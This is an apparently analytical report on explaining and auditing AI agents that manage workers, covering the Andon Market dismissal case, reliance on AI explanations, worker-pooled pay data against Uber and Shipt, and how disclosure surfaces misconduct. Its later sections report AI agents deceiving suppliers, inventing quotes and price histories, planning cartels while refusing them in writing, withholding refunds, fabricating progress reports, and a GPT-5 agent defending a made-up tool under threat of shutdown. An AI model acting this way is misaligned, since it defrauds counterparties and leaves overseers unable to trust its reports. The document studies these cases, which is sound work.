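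Models have improved since then. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that a second AI system detected misconduct much better when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. Most leading models could be monitored through their reasoning fairly well, though not perfectly. All the models in these experiments are older than the ones that have run Andon Market since it opened, so none of the percentages can be applied to Luna.

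For Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each of these three newer models ran a vending machine for a simulated year, six times over, starting with $500. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. The test did not measure whether models explain their own decisions faithfully, and suppliers in a simulated business are not staff. But a dismissal letter also goes to someone whose interests differ from those of the business, and a model told to make a profit may deceive that person too.

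### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An unfaithful explanation would matter less if readers could recognize it. Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested a related question in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on both its right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

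In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to judge people's occupations from short biographies. Participants saw an AI system's recommendation and a display of the words it was based on. When the display highlighted words that revealed the person's sex, participants thought the system was unfair and overruled it more often. When it highlighted words that looked relevant to the job, they accepted the system's recommendations, including mistaken ones that followed gender stereotypes. Neither display helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

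An employer could exploit this to reassure people. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and sex, then wrote explanations of it that mentioned only factors that seemed acceptable. People with legal training were many times more willing to trust the model after seeing these than after seeing explanations that disclosed the use of race and sex. The misleading explanations were accurate in a narrow sense, since the factors they mentioned predicted the model's decisions quite well.

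Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI system's advice. On hard mazes, people were less likely to follow bad advice when an explanation let them check the suggested route quickly. An explanation did not help if checking it took as much effort as solving the maze.

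In most of these experiments, participants were making decisions with an AI system's help. A dismissed worker, by contrast, has much more at stake, knows much more about the facts, and needs no persuading to look for mistakes. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns, Van Kleek, Veale and colleagues, 2018) tested people's reactions to hypothetical decisions about things like loans and insurance. Participants who saw only one style of explanation judged fairness mainly by the case itself, and the style made little visible difference. Workers are therefore probably harder to reassure than these studies suggest. But however motivated the worker is, she can count only her own late arrivals and has to trust the claim that Luna gave them the most weight.

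### Releasing the decision record

One response to doubtful reasons is to give the worker the decision record so they can look for the causes themselves. The record can show what information the agent had and the order of events. In the Andon Market case, it would show that the staff member's remark came after Luna proposed a milder step and before Luna recommended dismissal. It would also settle what the milder step was, which Scottish Legal News calls a formal warning and TechFeed calls a verbal caution. The Next Web also used the conversation logs to correct the impression that an AI had simply caught a worker being late and fired them.

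The order of events is good evidence of the cause but does not prove it. The fact about earlier warnings may have changed Luna's decision, or Luna might have moved towards dismissal after any reply that suggested its first answer was too soft, because models tend to change their answers when a user seems dissatisfied. The record looks the same in both cases. If the deployer has the model's written reasoning, the record includes that too, but it has the gaps that the experiments with hints revealed.

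Removing information about colleagues from the record is the main expense, and it can also make the remedy fail, because the deployer decides what to cut. Andon Labs publishes more of its agents' messages than almost anyone, yet it warned in 2025 that its examples may not show the full conversation. That is reasonable for a blog post, but in the record of a dismissal, the missing part could be the staff member's remark.

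The other difficulty is the length of the record. A worker dismissed for lateness could use Luna's friendlier messages to contest the decision, but would first have to find them among several months of stock orders. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) describes one such message. An employee announced a half-hour delay, then disappeared, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. Luna replied, in effect, that there was no need to worry and to stay safe.

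### Re-running the decision with one fact changed

Re-running a decision can test a cause directly. To find out how the remark affected Luna's recommendation at Andon Market, the lab could restore Luna's instructions, memory and messages as they were, delete the remark, and see how often Luna still recommended dismissal. It should also try replacing the remark with a neutral reply, such as "Are you sure?", in case Luna was responding to pressure rather than to the fact.

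The replay that Andon Labs did run answered another question. According to TechFeed, the lab put the same case to seven models, three times each:

| Model | Runs | Recommended dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven | 3 each | Every time |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | Never |
| The other two | 3 each | Presumably in some runs |
| GPT-4o, added later | Not stated | 20% of runs |

The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently, and The Star also reports that weaker models were more hesitant. Andon Labs has not said why GPT-5.6 Terra never chose dismissal. The lab added GPT-4o after someone on X predicted it would not fire anyone. Three runs cannot produce a result of 20%, so the lab must have run GPT-4o at least five times.

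Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal exactly half the time has a one in eight chance of recommending it in all three runs, and the same chance of never recommending it. Four of the seven models gave the same recommendation in all three runs, which is more than chance would normally produce. But a single model could easily avoid recommending dismissal three times by chance, so GPT-5.6 Terra may be more likely to recommend it than these results suggest.

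TechFeed links GPT-4o's leniency to its reputation for flattering users. That explanation is plausible but fits the set-up poorly, because the user was a staff member hinting that the worker should be dismissed. A model that flattered this user would have recommended dismissal.

The replay changed the model but kept the facts about the worker the same. It shows that the outcome depended partly on which model the shop was using that month, which a dismissal letter is unlikely to mention. It does not show whether the lateness, the snacks or the staff member's remark made the difference in Luna's decision.

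A second set of replays, about the applicant whom Luna wanted to hire next, came closer. In all 21 runs, the models recommended hiring. Huxiu reports that two-thirds of the models took the applicant's frequent job changes as a sign of wide experience, though these could have counted against the applicant. Andon Labs then reminded the models how the dismissed worker had behaved, and in 18 of the 21 runs they wanted to check references first. This properly tests the effect of adding one fact, and the fact clearly mattered. But after a trial shift, the models recommended hiring in 17 of 21 runs, even though no reference had been reached. A good trial shift might justify that, but otherwise the models had stated a condition for hiring that had little effect on whom they would hire.

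Large effects take few re-runs to detect. Twenty runs of each version are more than enough to tell a rate of 90% from one of 15%, but the lab would need nearly 400 of each to reliably distinguish 60% from 50%. The deployer also needs the saved memory and the original model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

Changing one fact can also make the file inconsistent. If the tester deletes the snack purchase but leaves a later message complaining about it, Luna may react to the mismatch. A re-run also tests only the facts someone thinks to change. A deployer might change the number of late arrivals, find a large effect, and truthfully report that lateness mattered, without testing the effect of its own staff member's remark. Letting the worker choose some of the changes would help, since she has reason to pick ones that are awkward for the deployer.

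### Having a human vouch for the reasons

The third remedy is for a named manager to sign the reasons and answer for them. In signing, the manager does not vouch for what happened inside the model. If the manager would have dismissed the worker for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, whatever Luna recommended, then lateness is the manager's reason, and any flaws in Luna's account matter much less. A manager can also be questioned about the reasons and, if caught lying, face consequences that a model does not.

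Having a manager sign the reasons for a decision works only if the manager reached the same view independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without an AI system, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Each of them could still have signed a list of respectable reasons for a choice the system had influenced.

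People may believe the reasons they give for a decision even when those reasons are wrong, because they are not very good at identifying the causes of their own decisions. Johansson, Hall, Sikström and colleagues (2005) showed participants two photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and secretly handed them the face they had rejected. Most swaps went unnoticed. Participants then explained their choice, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

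One safeguard is to have the manager read the file and write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This takes perhaps an hour for a dismissal, which is little compared with the harm of losing a job, but nobody would do it for every shift change. At Andon Labs, the staff member who told Luna about the written warning could usefully confirm just that the warning existed, who gave it and when, because Luna could only repeat the claim.

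### Three notices to the dismissed worker

The notices below are invented, but they use published facts about the case. The first gives a bare reason:

> We are ending your employment because you have repeatedly been late for work.

It is true, and many employers would probably send the same thing. The worker cannot tell from it how many late arrivals the lab counted, or that Luna was involved.

The second adds the rule and the data:

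> We are ending your employment because you were late for 17 of your 23 shifts. On one shift, when you were working alone, you opened the shop 68 minutes late. Under our handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness can lead to dismissal. You also bought snacks after Luna, our AI manager, had withdrawn its permission, ignored other instructions and were generally unreliable. Luna recommended your dismissal, and we agreed after reviewing its recommendation.

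This notice is much better because the worker can check the dates and point out that Luna had first approved the snacks. It is also the most likely to reassure an outsider, because every factor in it looks relevant to the job, as did the highlighted words that kept participants from overruling a biased system. But it wrongly suggests that Luna reached a conclusion by counting the late arrivals and applying the rule.

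The third adds the decision record to the second notice:

> Luna had lost track of the handbook and had not been applying the rule. It formally logged six of your late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. One of our staff then asked Luna to search its memory for the rule and to consider whether you were the right fit. Luna found the rule and proposed a warning. Our colleague replied that you had already had formal talks, including a written warning. Luna then recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. We chose dismissal. The messages are attached. If you did not receive a written warning, we ask that you tell us before the dismissal takes effect.

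The table shows what the worker could learn from each.

| Fact | Bare reason | With rule and data | With decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness was a ground | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| The count, the rule and the other grounds | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| An AI agent recommended the dismissal | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| The shop had not been applying its rule | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Luna first proposed a warning | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
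| A human told Luna about earlier warnings | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Luna offered a milder alternative | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Why the lab rejected the alternative | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Whether the remark caused the change | Hidden | Hidden | Suggested but not proved |
| Another model might have decided differently | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| How the shop treated other late staff | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

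A re-run without the remark would settle whether the remark caused the change, and the person who made the final choice could explain in a sentence why the lab turned down the two-week plan. Neither would take long. Andon Labs would least like to send the third notice, because it would have to admit that the shop ignored its own rule for weeks and that a human contributed to the recommendation.

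## What one worker's records show and what pooled records show

None of the three notices to the dismissed Andon Market worker covered how the shop had treated other late employees. Andon Labs could not have learned this from the worker's own file, because it depends on what is in the other employees' files. By contrast, a person who is falsely accused can often disprove the accusation with a single record.

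### Wrongs in a single file

If an agent logs a shop assistant as arriving at 9:20 when she arrived at 9:02, she only needs to see that entry to spot the error. She knows when she arrived, and may have a bus ticket or a message to prove it. The mistaken note about Marta's Saturdays was the same kind of error.

Sometimes one worker's records are enough to challenge a decision, but the worker can't analyze them without help. *Bargaining With the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how the campaign group Worker Info Exchange challenged Uber's deactivation of a driver. The group obtained the driver's location data through an access request and compared them with the activity on the driver's phone. This required experience with mapping and location data, which few drivers have.

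A gradual loss of work is harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a freelancer with an empty calendar can't tell whether the cause is falling demand, clients' preferences, a change in her profile or something the platform did. Wang suggests records that link each change in ranking to a date, a type of job and the work available at the time. With these, the freelancer might see that the platform lowered her ranking on 3 March even though there was as much work as before.

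She still could not see whether the site had done the same to most women, or to most people over 50, because she would need other people's records to know.

### How many decisions it takes to find a gap

Suppose that an agent at a chain of cafés decides who gets the premium shifts. It grants 30% of requests from workers under 40 and 24% of requests from older workers. Researchers usually look for such a gap with a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. The first means that if the agent treated both groups alike, the test would raise a false alarm one time in 20. The second means that if the gap is real and this large, the test would find it four times in five. The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly:

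n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For the cafés, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.0036, or about 855 decisions per group. Detecting a smaller gap requires many more decisions. With rates of 30% and 27%, the test would need about 3,550 per group.

An older worker who makes ten requests a week would take 86 weeks to collect 855 decisions, and she would still have none about workers under 40 to compare them with. If the employer published the younger group's rate, she could test her own record against it after about 44 weeks. But she would learn only that she gets fewer premium shifts than they do, not why. The reason might be that she asks for the most popular ones.

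Twenty workers in each group would make 200 requests a week, so their pooled records would be enough after just over four weeks. This is the best case, because the formula assumes that all decisions are independent, and repeated decisions about one person are not. If the agent has noted in its memory that Ana is unreliable, the note may affect all ten of her requests this week and all ten next week. A fortieth decision about Ana therefore adds much less information than a first decision about somebody new.

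The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per worker. ρ (rho) measures how alike the decisions about one person are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table shows how long the café workers would need for different values of ρ.

| ρ | Typical variation in workers' own success rates | Weeks needed with 20 workers per group | Weeks needed with 100 workers per group |
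|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4 to 5 percentage points | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 6 points | 29 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 10 points | Never | 1.4 |

The "never" is correct because the two groups of 20 may differ by chance, and more weeks of records only describe the same people more precisely. When ρ is 0.05, the test needs at least 43 workers per group, however long their records are. Adding workers to a pool therefore helps more than extending the records of those already in it.

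Long tests also work poorly for agents, because 29 weeks of decisions could come from several models that behave differently. Even when a gap passes the test, its cause is unknown until somebody checks what each group asked for.

### Uber's pay after dynamic pricing

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each British fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see in the app what a passenger had paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

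*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied the change using records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange obtained the records through access requests on the drivers' behalf. The Oxford researchers also held a session with 15 drivers to help decide what to measure. Those drivers cared about pay for all the time they were available, which an employment tribunal had defined as working time. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger.

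| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay by Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the year after the change than in the year before, and 21 earned more. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation but are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

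Uber's claim that its average share had stayed the same was therefore true. But Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and lost money on some others, which the average doesn't show. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for each week, which doesn't show this either. A driver looking only at his own falling pay could easily have blamed traffic, bad luck or the new drivers on the road.

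New drivers may be part of the explanation. The study has no comparison group that stayed on the old system, and Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. The 114 drivers also all kept driving for two years. Anyone who quit because the pay had become too low is missing, so the losses could be larger than they look.

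Their claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on a later year's. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than using the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, which they attribute to dynamic pricing. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, which is hard to explain if the new pricing had made past trips useless for predicting pay. Uber changed the meaning of at least one data field in February 2022, so problems with the 2022 records may partly explain the low score.

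### Shipt's new formula

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its American workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it moved them to an unpublished formula that it said would reflect the effort an order took. Some workers thought their pay had fallen, and organisers began collecting screenshots of pay histories and typing them into a spreadsheet.

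Calacci and Pentland worked with the organisers to automate this. Workers sent their screenshots to a phone number, and a program read the figures and replied with each worker's average pay and tips. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Because the old formula was public, they could calculate what each order would have paid under it.

Under the new formula, the average worker earned $0.57 more per order, but 41% of workers earned less than they would have before. Half of those lost at least 10%. The same people lost money week after week, so this was more than random variation. Shipt had defended the change by saying average base pay had "remain[ed] consistent overall", which was compatible with the findings but didn't show that many workers had taken a cut.

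This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because each order serves as its own control. A quiet summer, for example, cannot explain why a particular order paid $12 instead of $14. But the design depends on reading the screenshots correctly. The program sometimes dropped a digit and read a $16 order as $6, which would look like a large pay cut under the new formula. The researchers removed orders whose figures did not add up, which should have caught most of these errors.

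They could not find out why some workers lost, because location did not explain it and they had no other information about the workers. If the new formula had paid women less, the pooled records would not have shown it. Checking for such a difference requires knowing which group each worker belongs to, and workers may be reluctant to give a stranger their sex or ethnicity along with their income.

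### FairFare and the Colorado law

In 2023, a union in Colorado failed to win passage of a bill on ride-hailing transparency. Some of its organisers thought legislators had believed the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, describe a tool they built with the union to give it its own data.

The researchers first suggested putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their account if a passenger complained. The final tool relies on Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data when a worker logs in through it. The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed records of 76,625 Uber trips from 2017 to 2024.

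Uber kept 30% of the fare on average. Its share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. The drivers had guessed 55%, so the data partly vindicated Uber. The average is also somewhat too high, because the researchers left out trips on which Uber lost money. The Oxford study included them.

Under a Colorado law signed in June 2024, ride-hailing apps have had to show drivers after each trip, since February 2025, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The organisers said Calacci and colleagues' data had helped them negotiate, especially examples of trips on which Uber kept 80% or more. The researchers caution that they cannot trace any wording in the law to their data, and that their evidence is one interview with two organisers who hoped to keep working with them. They also found that averages were of little use in public campaigning, where a single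 outrageous trip is more persuasive.

Under the law, any Colorado driver can now work out Uber's share of a trip from the screen, without pooled records. The law does not set a minimum share or minimum pay for drivers.

### Findings that needed no pool

In December 2020, a Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo without counting how many strikers had lost shifts. Riders booked their shifts on Mondays. Those with the best scores could choose at 11 am, while others had to wait until 3 or 5 pm. A rider's score fell if they missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason. Unions belonging to CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, argued that this penalised anyone who went on strike.

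The judge agreed that the rule was indirect discrimination, meaning that it treated everyone alike but put a protected group at a disadvantage. The unions only had to make discrimination plausible. Deliveroo then had to disprove it, but did not show the court in detail how its algorithm worked. Its system already made exceptions for some accidents and technical faults, so the company could evidently take reasons into account when it wanted to.

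Nobody needed pooled records because the harmful rule could be stated in a sentence. Looking for such a rule is less likely to work with an agent. If a manager tells the agent to "reward commitment", there is no rule about strikes to find, and the only evidence that strikers lose out may be what happens to them.

Regulators can inspect a company directly. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, and in 2021 fined it €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its roughly 19,000 riders on measures such as customer ratings and work at busy times, and riders with higher scores got first choice of shifts. The Garante found that the company had not properly explained the system, ensured that its results were accurate and fair, or given riders an adequate way to contest them.

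The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in 2022 and the company's system sent him a message closing his account. In 2024 it fined the company €5 million. It found, among other things, that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, for a time even when riders were not using it. Independent researchers had reported a similar problem in 2023 after examining the app's data traffic. A skilled person can do this kind of inspection with one phone. It can show what data leave the phone, but not how the company's servers use them to assign work.

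The Dutch fine against Uber for automated suspensions also resulted from an official investigation. Sterling reports that it was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, but it came six years after the French regulator CNIL received the drivers' complaint.

| Finding | Disclosure needed | Who did the analysis | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's pay in Britain | Complete files from 258 access requests | Oxford researchers, with drivers and Worker Info Exchange | Worker Info Exchange uses the results in its campaigns |
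| Shipt's pay cuts | Workers' pay histories and the old formula | Researchers, with organisers | Workers protested, but Shipt completed the switch |
| Uber's share in Colorado | Fares and drivers' pay, through a payroll data company | Researchers, with a union | A law requires apps to show both figures |
| Deliveroo's ranking | The booking rules | Union lawyers and a judge | €50,000 in damages; Deliveroo had already dropped the system |
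| Foodinho's scores, 2021 | The company's systems and documents | The Garante | A fine and orders to correct the system |
| Foodinho's app and account closures, 2024 | The company's systems and the app's data traffic | The Garante; separately, independent researchers | A fine and a ban on using facial recognition to check riders' identity |
| Uber's suspensions | The company's practices from 2018 to 2022 | The Dutch authority, with its French counterpart | A fine, which Uber is appealing |

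The official routes led to orders and penalties, while the records workers pooled themselves mostly led to arguments. But the official routes depend on a regulator deciding to investigate, and none of the official findings in the table were about how much people were paid.

### The lawsuit over dynamic pay

WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, is bringing a collective action against Uber and wants to use pooled records to win a court order about pay. In November 2025, it sent Uber a formal letter demanding that the company stop using AI to set pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). By early September 2026, it had filed the claim at the Amsterdam District Court, asking the court to declare Uber's conduct unlawful, order the company to stop and award damages. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm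 for drivers* (2026) reports that the foundation also accuses Uber of unlawfully training its algorithm on drivers' past data.

The action relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain and could be worth billions of euros, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* puts the claimed loss for British drivers at an average of £5,300 a year. For 100,000 British drivers, that would be £530 million a year. The £5,300 figure comes from a preliminary estimate by Oxera, an economics consultancy that WIE International hired. The estimate covers only Britain and the Netherlands, although the action includes drivers in five other countries.

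The Oxford study helps this case less than one might expect. In *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the foundation dates the harm from 2020, when Uber began setting prices before each trip. The study compares the year before February 2023 with the year after, so its baseline already falls within the disputed period.

The two sides also disagree about whether Uber personalises pay. Drivers say the app has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Uber replies that it does not adjust prices to an individual driver's behaviour and uses information about the trip, such as its length and destination.

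Settling this would require records of offers made to different drivers for the same trip at the same moment. Records pooled from 258 of 100,000 drivers will contain very few such offers, but Uber presumably has millions. The most important evidence may therefore be available only if the court orders Uber to disclose it.

Uber rejects all the allegations. The case is at an early stage, and under Dutch law the court must first decide whether the foundation may represent the drivers. Litigation Finance Insider reports that Innsworth Capital, which funds lawsuits, is paying for the action. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress called in May 2026 for a ban on dynamic pricing, as Partington (2026) reported in *Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on "dynamic pricing"*.

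### Who volunteers

People who think a company has cheated them are more likely to hand over their records. The Oxford drivers had all signed up with a campaign group, and the Colorado drivers came through a union. So 93 out of 114 is a poor estimate of the share of Uber's British drivers who lost money, and 41% may be too high for Shipt's workforce of about 200,000.

The bias matters less for comparisons within each person's records. Those Shipt workers earned less than the old formula would have paid them, whatever their reasons for volunteering.

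Fear can bias a pool in the other direction. FairFare's organisers said that some drivers stayed wary despite repeated reassurance, and the most vulnerable workers may be the least willing to take part. A pool may also include too few people from a particular group to study them. Only about ten of the Oxford drivers (4%) were women, far too few to test whether Uber pays women less. The people running a pool could recruit more women, but they would have to know in advance that they wanted to answer this question.

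### Files that are hard to use

Uber typically answered an access request with 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them spreadsheets. The files had no trip ID numbers, so the Oxford researchers had to match payments to trips by when each occurred. They also lost a year of data on Uber's share because the meaning of the passenger fare field changed. A driver with only one set of these files would have little chance of making sense of them.

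A company could fix most of this cheaply by giving every trip a number, explaining each field and saying when a field's meaning changes. Shipt's app let workers view their pay history but not export it, so they photographed their screens. Argyle spared FairFare's drivers that work, but they had to trust another company with their login. FairFare also could not cover Lyft, because Argyle's Lyft data did not include passengers' fares.

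### Who can run a pool

Somebody has to make the requests, chase the company, clean the files and keep them secure. Worker Info Exchange does this with the drivers' written authority. For the Oxford study, the first round of processing took place on a laptop that only one senior member of staff could use, and the researchers received records without names. The researchers published their code and data, so Uber can check the results. This matters because the organisation that collected the records is linked to the one suing Uber.

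Unions have their members' trust but often lack analysts. University researchers can do the analysis, but only until their project ends, and when Calacci and Pentland published, no workers' group had yet used the Shipt tool without researchers. The Driver's Seat Cooperative in the United States let gig workers own their pooled data together. Calacci and Pentland note that a co-operative is supposed to pay its members dividends, so it needs a way to make money from their data. They mention data trusts, in which trustees manage the data for the members, as an alternative. Whoever holds the pooled records also has to protect co-workers whose details appear in them.

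The employer already has everyone's records in one format, so it could pool them without recruiting volunteers or cleaning the data. But it has less reason to look for a gap that it would then have to explain. An outsider could check the employer's figures against the files of a few dozen workers, which would at least show whether it had left out inconvenient records.

A shop with six employees can't build a useful pool of records. But if an agent manages the employees, the deployer can re-run it with their names or ages swapped and collect 855 decisions of each kind overnight. This would detect an agent that reacts to a name, but not one that favours people who are free on Saturdays, which would disadvantage mothers if they are most of the people who aren't free.

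## Whether disclosure exposes misaligned behaviour

The drivers who pooled their records wanted to know what companies like Uber had chosen to do, but an AI agent can also do things its deployer never chose. One argument for disclosure is that giving managed people more information about an agent makes it more likely that someone will notice misaligned behaviour and the deployer will correct it.

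### From a trace to a correction

Information disclosed to a worker leads to a correction only if the behaviour leaves a trace she can see and she recognises it as a sign that something is wrong. She must then report it, and the deployer must act on her report.

Suppose that the chances of these are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the odds shrink. Multiplied together they give 0.03, so one worker has a 3% chance of getting the behaviour corrected. If n workers act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

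1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

This gives about a 9% chance of catching misaligned behaviour in a small shop with three workers and a 78% chance in a warehouse with fifty.

But workers in the same place do not act independently. If an agent lies to a supplier on the phone and nobody records the call, none of the fifty can see a trace. If the deployer doesn't want to hear about it, the tenth report may do no better than the first. When all the workers depend on the same trace and the same response from the deployer, the formula becomes:

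0.5 × 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.3)ⁿ]

However many workers there are, this never rises above 25%.

| What all the workers share | 1 worker | 3 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 9% | 78% |
| The trace | 3% | 8% | 48% |
| The trace and the deployer's response | 3% | 8% | 25% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a worker who notices a problem can tell her colleagues, and a deployer that ignores one complaint may listen to ten. But fear spreads in the same way, because the other 49 workers will hear about it if the first person to complain loses her shifts.

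Disclosure mainly affects whether people can see a trace and whether they recognise it. If opening the decision record raised the chance of a visible trace from 0.5 to 0.8, the limit for a large workforce would rise from 25% to 40%. If the deployer acted on only one report in ten, the same disclosure would raise the limit from 5% to 8%. More information will also produce more mistaken reports, which the formula leaves out. A deployer that has investigated 20 false alarms may not investigate the next report.

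### Which behaviour leaves a trace

Some of what Luna, the agent at Andon Market, told reporters was easy to check. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* recounts a phone call before the shop opened in April 2026, in which Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the brand. The shop does not sell tea, as Luna admitted by email a few minutes later, adding, "I don't know why I said that." Luna's voice ran on a small, fast Google model and the rest of Luna on Claude, so one model was probably correcting another. In a separate email Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who dealt with Luna most, knew that a human had signed it.

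Anyone working in the shop could have spotted the mistake about the tea by looking at the shelves. But Luna made both statements to a journalist, so the staff would not have seen either until the article appeared.

Luna can look at still images from the security camera. In one of them it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, and it then tightened the handbook's rules on phones. Staff could read the new rule but could not learn from it what had prompted the change. Felix Johnson, one of the employees, told NBC News that he knew an AI was watching, so he already knew about the camera. The decision record would also have shown that a picture of one colleague led to the new rule for everybody.

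Staff would have been much less likely to notice the conduct that Andon Labs found in Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending-machine business. The lab's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the version where models compete. In the lab's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier, saying that a rival was "quoting lower".

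NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which the model refused a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The lab found this by reading both the model's emails and its written reasoning. A worker who could read only the emails would have thought the agent was behaving very well. The prices would not have revealed much either, because matching a rival's prices is often legal. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

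The people affected can sometimes see misconduct without any disclosure. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid its simulated customers just $8.54 in refunds over six runs. A real customer would know that a refund had not arrived. The same model invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, and a shop assistant would have to read the negotiations and know that nobody had made those offers to detect this.

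These rates do not apply to real shops. Fable 5 often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Behaviour also differs a lot between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors.

### Who noticed

A trace is useful only to someone who knows enough to see what is wrong with it. An agent called Mona runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. The baristas knew that the café had no stove, so when Mona ordered 120 eggs, they told it that they couldn't cook them. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. This was an error rather than misaligned behaviour, but the baristas could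 notice it without training in AI or access to Mona's records.

The journalist Evan Ratliff had a similar advantage at HurumoAI, a startup he staffed with AI agents, as he told Scientific American. The agents reported on product development, user testing and marketing, but much of this activity was "made up", according to Dataconomy. Ratliff told the agent acting as chief technology officer that he wanted to hear only about real things. Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?* also mentions a human employee who reported to AI managers, but Ratliff was the company's human decision-maker, so his discovery is weak evidence of what that employee would have noticed.

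An agent can make a false account harder to recognise by adding convincing details. In 2025 an Andon Labs vending agent running on GPT-5 told Axel Backlund, a co-founder of the lab, that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and then paused for a human to approve the order. No such script existed. When Backlund doubted the claim, the agent gave him the tool's name, its inputs and an example of how to call it. Even when he threatened to replace the model or shut it down, it did not admit that it had made the script up. Backlund knew which tools the agent had, but a café worker without that knowledge would probably have been reassured by the same answers, like the people in the experiments who trusted an AI system more when its explanation looked relevant.

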